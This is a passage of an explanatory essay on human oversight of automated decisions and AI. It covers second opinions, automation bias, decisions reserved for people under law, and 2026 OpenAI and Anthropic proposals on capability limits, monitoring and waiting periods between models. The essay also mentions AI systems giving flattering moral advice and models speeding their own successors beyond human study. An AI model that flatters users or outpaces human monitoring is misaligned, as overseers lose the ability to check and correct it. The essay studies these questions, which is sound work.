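If no such evidence exists, a second system can still help, as long as it makes different mistakes. If two systems are each right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 99.7% of the time. As with the doctor and the software, their agreement is weaker evidence the more errors they share, and adding more systems does not remove a shared error.

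Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that once a person's errors overlap enough with an AI's, no rule for combining their answers and confidence levels can beat the better of the two. Their result does not cover discussions in which the person and the AI work out a new answer together.

People can measure how often two systems miss the same questions without understanding either system, as long as they have test questions with known answers. If two systems each miss 50 of 1,000 questions and their errors are independent, they should miss only two or three of the same questions. If they miss 25 of the same questions, people should put much less weight on their agreement. As with other track records, this result may not carry over to harder questions, where nobody knows the answers and the systems' errors may overlap more.

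*AutoAnalysis* faced this problem itself. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and an agent from a different model family audited random samples. The auditor agreed closely with the other agents, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. The researchers also checked 30 papers themselves at each stage. Even if they had found no mistakes, a sample that small could only have shown that the error rate at each stage was probably below about 10%.

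A second opinion can also easily lose its independence in practice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) instructed a version of GPT-4 to assess each medical case independently before considering the physician's diagnosis. The physicians pasted in their own answers with the case, and the transcripts suggested that these answers influenced the AI's supposedly independent assessment. A physician who took the AI's agreement as confirmation would partly have been counting their own opinion twice. The simplest protection is to withhold the first opinion until the second adviser has answered.

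### Keeping critics able to criticise

A common proposal is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research in which such measures reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three measures meant to make people think before accepting advice failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

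Everett and colleagues also found no gain in accuracy from answering first. They randomly assigned 70 physicians either to answer before consulting the AI or to consult it from the start. Those who answered first scored 82% and the others 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75%. The AI alone scored 87% in the main analysis, though the paper's summary gives 90%. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding physicians who did not follow the instructions.

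The extra minute may still be worthwhile because it gives the physician practice and leaves a record of what they would have decided alone. Once the outcomes are known, the hospital can calculate how many of the AI's errors and how many of its correct answers each physician overturns. It could then let each physician overrule the AI only in the kinds of cases where their objections have helped.

Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice decides. In all ten of their datasets, this was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

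The procedure's advantage over the AI alone disappears as the AI improves. With two doctors who are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the procedure would raise the software's accuracy from 90% to 92.8%. But if the software is right 95% of the time, the procedure would lower accuracy, because the software is still slightly more likely to be right when both doctors disagree with it. A hospital with such good software might do better to use the second doctor for audits.

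Critics also need to find out when they were wrong. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants learned the right answers as they went along in only ten. Human–AI teams in those studies tended to do better, especially when the AI also explained its advice. The evidence is tentative, because no study had compared the same task with and without feedback. If the effect is real, the average results underestimate what people can learn to do with a chest scan, where a biopsy soon settles many cases. This would apply less to a fifty-year energy plan, because its critics get almost no feedback while they can still use it.

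The most direct way to keep a skill is to practice it regularly without help. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports on a year-long study of 42 hospital staff after AI began to draft radiation plans for cancer patients. One specialist made at least one plan a week without the AI. A physicist got colleagues to predict the AI's plan before running the AI, and whoever came closest won a free coffee. Another participant reviewed a case with the AI off after three instant approvals in a row.

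The researchers also added a display showing which colleagues had changed earlier plans and why. Staff said that seeing others override the AI made them question their own quick approvals and helped them keep their skills. The study did not measure whether the display or the weekly exercises improved anyone's planning.

When one physicist argued for time to practise by hand, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." But the practice may take little time. If a planner makes 20 plans a week, and each takes 100 minutes by hand and 85 minutes with AI, using AI for all of them saves five hours. Making one plan by hand would reduce that saving by 15 minutes. However, one plan in 20 may be too little practice, since even one day in five preserved little skill in the model by Park and colleagues.

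## Decisions reserved for people

Law, rules and custom keep some decisions for people even where a machine might decide better, as The Wall Street Journal essay urged for questions it left open. Reserving these decisions can harm people whom the machine would have served better, so it needs a different defence from audits and regular practice, which help people catch a machine's errors.

Reserving decisions for people could do a lot of harm in bail cases. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tested a program on past New York City cases in which judges had decided whether to jail defendants before trial. They estimated that following the program could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% without increasing missed court dates. Anyone who wants to keep bail decisions for judges therefore has to justify jailing defendants whom the program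 would have released.

### Choices that turn on values

A machine's choice for the patient with the blood clot can be "better" only as judged by that patient's own values, and a patient who is awake can state them. Many people also work out what they want only while making the choice. A patient therefore has good reason to keep the decision even if a machine could predict what they would choose.

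The reason for leaving a treatment decision to people is weaker when the patient is unconscious. In a 2006 review, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other stand-ins correctly predicted what patients would want 68% of the time. If a program predicted correctly 80% of the time, leaving the choice to relatives would mean that 120 more patients in every 1,000 got a treatment they would have refused or were denied one they wanted. Some patients would still rather have their family decide, and a hospital could ask patients about this in advance.

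Forecasts contain value judgments. This complicates a common proposal for public decisions, in which machines forecast the results of each option and people choose. Planners usually discount future harm by a percentage for each year of delay. At 1% a year, £1 billion of damage in 50 years counts as about £608 million today, but at 5% it counts as about £87 million. If an AI system compares two energy plans at 5%, it has largely settled how much the next generation matters before anyone votes. Voters keep control of the decision only if they can see and change that percentage.

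### Someone to hold responsible

Many people want a person to make serious decisions so that someone will have to answer for them.

Accountability doesn't require a person to make every decision. No engineer decides when a car's anti-lock brakes should release a wheel, yet the manufacturer can be liable if the brakes fail. Similarly, a hospital could be held accountable for choosing its diagnostic software and for how well it tested the software. The need for accountability is therefore a much stronger reason for people to decide whether to use a system than for them to make each of its decisions.

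Adding a person to an automated system can even shift blame away from those with the most control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who police said had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Her failure was serious, but Uber had also given her the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge had warned people do badly.

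### A hearing before a person

People who apply for asylum or a disability benefit can reasonably expect a chance to explain their case to a person. A hearing can bring out new facts, but that advantage disappears if a machine collects the facts better. Even then, a hearing reflects the idea that anyone with power over a person's life should have to listen and reply to them. The psychologist Tom Tyler has also found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair and gave them a say.

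The strongest reply is that hearings can leave people without benefits they are owed. Suppose officials who hold hearings refuse 8% of valid claims and a program refuses 3%. Out of 10,000 people with valid claims, the officials would refuse 500 more than the program would, and few of those people would think a hearing made up for the lost money.

A rule can avoid much of this drawback by reserving only refusals for people. Under a California law in force since January 2025, health insurers may approve treatment automatically, but only a licensed professional may refuse it as medically unnecessary. In the benefits example, the program would immediately approve 9,700 of the valid claims, and the people who made the other 300 would get a hearing. This works less well where approving one person's request means refusing another's, as in a custody case.

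### Errors that nobody can undo

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five approaching American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

A more reliable system would have made such alarms rarer, but a human veto can be useful even when the machine is the better judge. Suppose a system correctly decides whether to take an irreversible step 99% of the time, a person does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both must agree, the chance of taking the step when it is unjustified falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, but the person also blocks about a tenth of the justified steps that the system would have taken. If justified and unjustified cases are equally common, the veto is worthwhile when a wrongful step does more than 11 times as much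 harm as a missed one, as a mistaken nuclear launch easily would.

Waiting for a person's approval can also do permanent harm. The neurologist Jeffrey Saver estimated in 2006 that a typical large stroke destroys 1.9 million neurons a minute. If a hospital's software could safely start the right treatment, the patient would lose about 38 million neurons during a 20-minute wait for a doctor's approval. The case for a veto is strongest when treatment can safely be delayed for a while, as is often true of surgery on a slow-growing tumour but not of treatment for a stroke.

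### Deferring on moral questions

Reserving questions of value for people would be harder to defend if a machine's judgments about values were more accurate than theirs, as Bostrom thought a superintelligence's might be. Philosophers have long disputed whether people should defer even to one another on moral questions.

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), Robert Howell imagines an app that answers moral questions as easily as a map app finds a route. Using the map seems sensible, but something seems wrong with a person who has to look up whether cruelty is bad. Alison Hills tries to explain the difference in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor believes that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend told her so. Hills accepts that Eleanor may know this, but thinks she doesn't understand it, because she could not explain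 why it is wrong or work out what follows for a similar case, such as wearing leather. If Eleanor gives up meat, she does the right thing without acting on the reasons that make it right.

David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that a person's moral mistakes may harm others. Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a war and knows that a friend judges such questions more reliably. If they rely on their own judgment anyway, they expose other people to a greater risk of serious injustice for the sake of their own moral achievement.

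Enoch's argument is convincing when the adviser is more reliable, but this is unusually hard to establish. People can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but Sarah McGrath has argued that they have no comparable independent check on a supposed moral expert. They could test an AI system on questions where nearly everyone agrees, but they most need help where common opinion is wrong. In a society that accepted slavery, a system that condemned it would have lost marks on such a test.

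Danica Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly higher than that of The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column written by a philosopher. But people might also like flattering advice, so high ratings can't replace a test of whether advice is sound.

People can benefit from an AI system's moral insight without deferring to it, because they can often assess a moral argument once they hear it. If Eleanor's friend had described how farm animals suffer, Eleanor could have judged for herself whether this was a good reason to stop eating them. An AI system could do the same for a whole society by pointing out a harm that people have ignored. But a persuasive argument may be unsound, as in the debate experiments.

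OpenAI does not want its models to impose moral conclusions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal but not one its models should pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* that people should retain oversight of any system that can develop its own objectives, with no time limit. Much of their case concerns systems with bad aims, so it would be weaker if people had established that a system's aims were good. Even then, disagreement about what to value would be a reason to leave that choice to people, and Greenblatt's plan for handing over safety research keeps it with them for the long run.

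### What the law reserves

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

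Courts have had to decide how much human involvement takes a decision outside the article:

- **SCHUFA (2023).** A German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the lenders made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the agency could have said that it decided nothing, and the lender that a person had decided.
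- **Uber (2023).** Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that its staff had made the decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was more than symbolic.
- **Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025).** A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

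In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article so that companies could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and courts, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. When a remote biometric system, such as a face-recognition camera, identifies someone, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other high-risk systems, people must be able to intervene, but Article 14 does not require a person to make each decision.

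Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing it came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

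Countries differ on how far courts may rely on automated assessments. When a French court must assess someone's behaviour, the law forbids it to base its decision on automated processing meant to evaluate that person's personality. China's Supreme People's Court declared in 2022 that AI may assist judges but must not replace them. American courts have been more permissive about scores that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), Indiana's Supreme Court let judges consider such scores at sentencing but not treat them as aggravating or mitigating circumstances. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to use a score from a secret commercial formula, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits.

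Of the decisions reserved for people, the use of nuclear weapons has the highest stakes but the least legal protection. On 16 November 2024, US president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over that decision, but they signed no treaty and set up no inspections. Their statement also does not rule out using AI for early warning and planning strikes, so a president could make the final decision within minutes, based on information that no person had checked.

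### When a person only signs

Most of these rules assume that a person who can overrule a machine will do so when it is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021), a survey of 41 such policies, found that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies require. They tend to miss the algorithm's errors, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. For example, Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to overrule a recommendation of release without cash bail for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores.

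Green also argues that requiring human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about a bad algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the official. The warnings in *Loomis* illustrate the problem, because judges were supposed to be cautious about a formula they could not examine.

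Whether a person really makes the decision depends on four things:

- **Time.** In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Green has made the same point about people who review banned Gmail accounts on a tight schedule, as Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) notes.
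- **Information.** An official who sees only a score can accept or reject it but has no basis for doing either. European data protection authorities say that a reviewer should consider all the relevant data.
- **Competence.** The reviewer has to be much more likely to overturn a wrong answer than a correct one. An agency can measure this by slipping files with deliberately wrong recommendations into the normal workload.
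- **Power to refuse.** The reviewer must be able to say no without being punished for it. Polish job centres once used a program to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they got. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. The reasons included lack of time and fear of repercussions from their supervisors.

A very good system should rarely be overruled, so a low rate of refusals does not prove that clerks are rubber-stamping its decisions. A fairer test is to plant errors in some files. If clerks approve those files as readily as the others, their signatures provide no protection.

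Green wants institutions to take over most oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. People would make their decision at a stage when they have more time and better evidence. The proposal also fits the argument about accountability, because the agency's leaders would answer for adopting the system.

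Under the proposal, if public approval takes two years, people will face the old procedure in the meantime, even though it may be worse than the new one. Green's evidence also comes largely from officials who reviewed one case after another with simple risk scores, so it is less relevant to rare decisions that people have days to prepare for, such as whether to train a more powerful AI system.

### Proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic

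In autumn 2026 the leaders of two major AI companies published plans for keeping people in control of AI. On 29 October OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

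According to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The same applies to predictions about what society would choose. This rule would stop a model from acting on its forecast of a vote on the energy plans, even if the forecast were accurate.

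Mowshowitz objects that the five values often conflict and many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give a model little guidance in hard cases. One hard case is a user who wants the model to make all their decisions. Obeying respects the user's choice but may leave them less able to choose later. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully follow the rules, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

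On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. AI companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the system. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

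Altman and Brockman would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* collects several objections. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures on private code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

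Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far a system exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models were better than people at predicting the next word, although the models were far worse at most other things. A limit "relative to people" would therefore have to be based on other tests. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

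Earlier the same day, Anthropic's chief executive had argued for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) set out the five rules Amodei wants:

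- Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
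- Companies could not go beyond certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period is meant to stop AI systems from improving one another faster than people can study them. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build its next model, and each new model cuts the time needed for the following one by 30%. The tenth model would then take about a week, and all ten would take 583 days. If the company stopped work for 75 days between models, the ten would take 1,258 days, and people would have at least 75 days to examine each one. In practice, the company could keep working with its older models during the wait, which would then add less time to the total.

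Critics of Amodei's plan disagree about whether it goes too far or not far enough. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that it makes the regulator a single point of failure and favours large companies that can afford many lawyers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think slowing down is not enough and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but warns that companies could game the risk reports and that tests achieve little unless failing them has consequences. Companies have also given the evaluators they already host less access than employees, partly to protect trade secrets.

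After Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* why anyone should let the industry police itself when Anthropic was winning the commercial race. In his later essay, Amodei partly answers this by calling for laws that would bind Anthropic too. Such laws may not pass. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have shown interest in regulation, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may be unreceptive.

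### When rivals drop their reservations

A country can reserve some decisions for people regardless of what other countries do. If another country let software sentence criminals, French defendants would still benefit from having a human judge. Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because a country might fear that a faster rival would strike first. But a country with submarines that could survive an attack can wait for a person to decide. A warship under missile attack has only seconds to respond, and navies already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically.

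AI companies are closer to the warship's position, because a company that waits may lose its lead. OpenAI says pausing training in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other companies were following comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Google, meanwhile, released four models between mid-October and 18 November.

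Whether an agreement between companies would last depends on what each would gain by breaking it. Suppose two companies each score 4 if both keep a waiting period and 1 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that company scores 3 and the other scores 0. Each company then prefers to wait as long as it is confident that the other will, so published figures and outside evaluators could be enough to sustain the agreement. But if each company scores only 3 when both wait, and a company that drops the waiting period alone scores 4, each gains by cheating even when it trusts the other. The agreement then needs a penalty of more than 1 point, or more than 2 if cheats are caught only half the time.

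Altman and Brockman's proposal has no penalties, so it could work in the first situation but not the second. Such agreements may also break competition law, and *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on how to limit that risk. Legislation could provide penalties and remove the legal doubt. Amodei prefers legislation because a single company that abandons its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

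An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies stopped work for 75 days after each model and Chinese companies never did, three waits would use up more than seven months of that lead. Amodei hopes to protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and wants the two countries to coordinate on safety. Export controls give American companies time for the waits, but they may also make China less willing to agree to waits of its own.

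According to InfoCom, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on future models. This voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one that Amodei wants the law to require.
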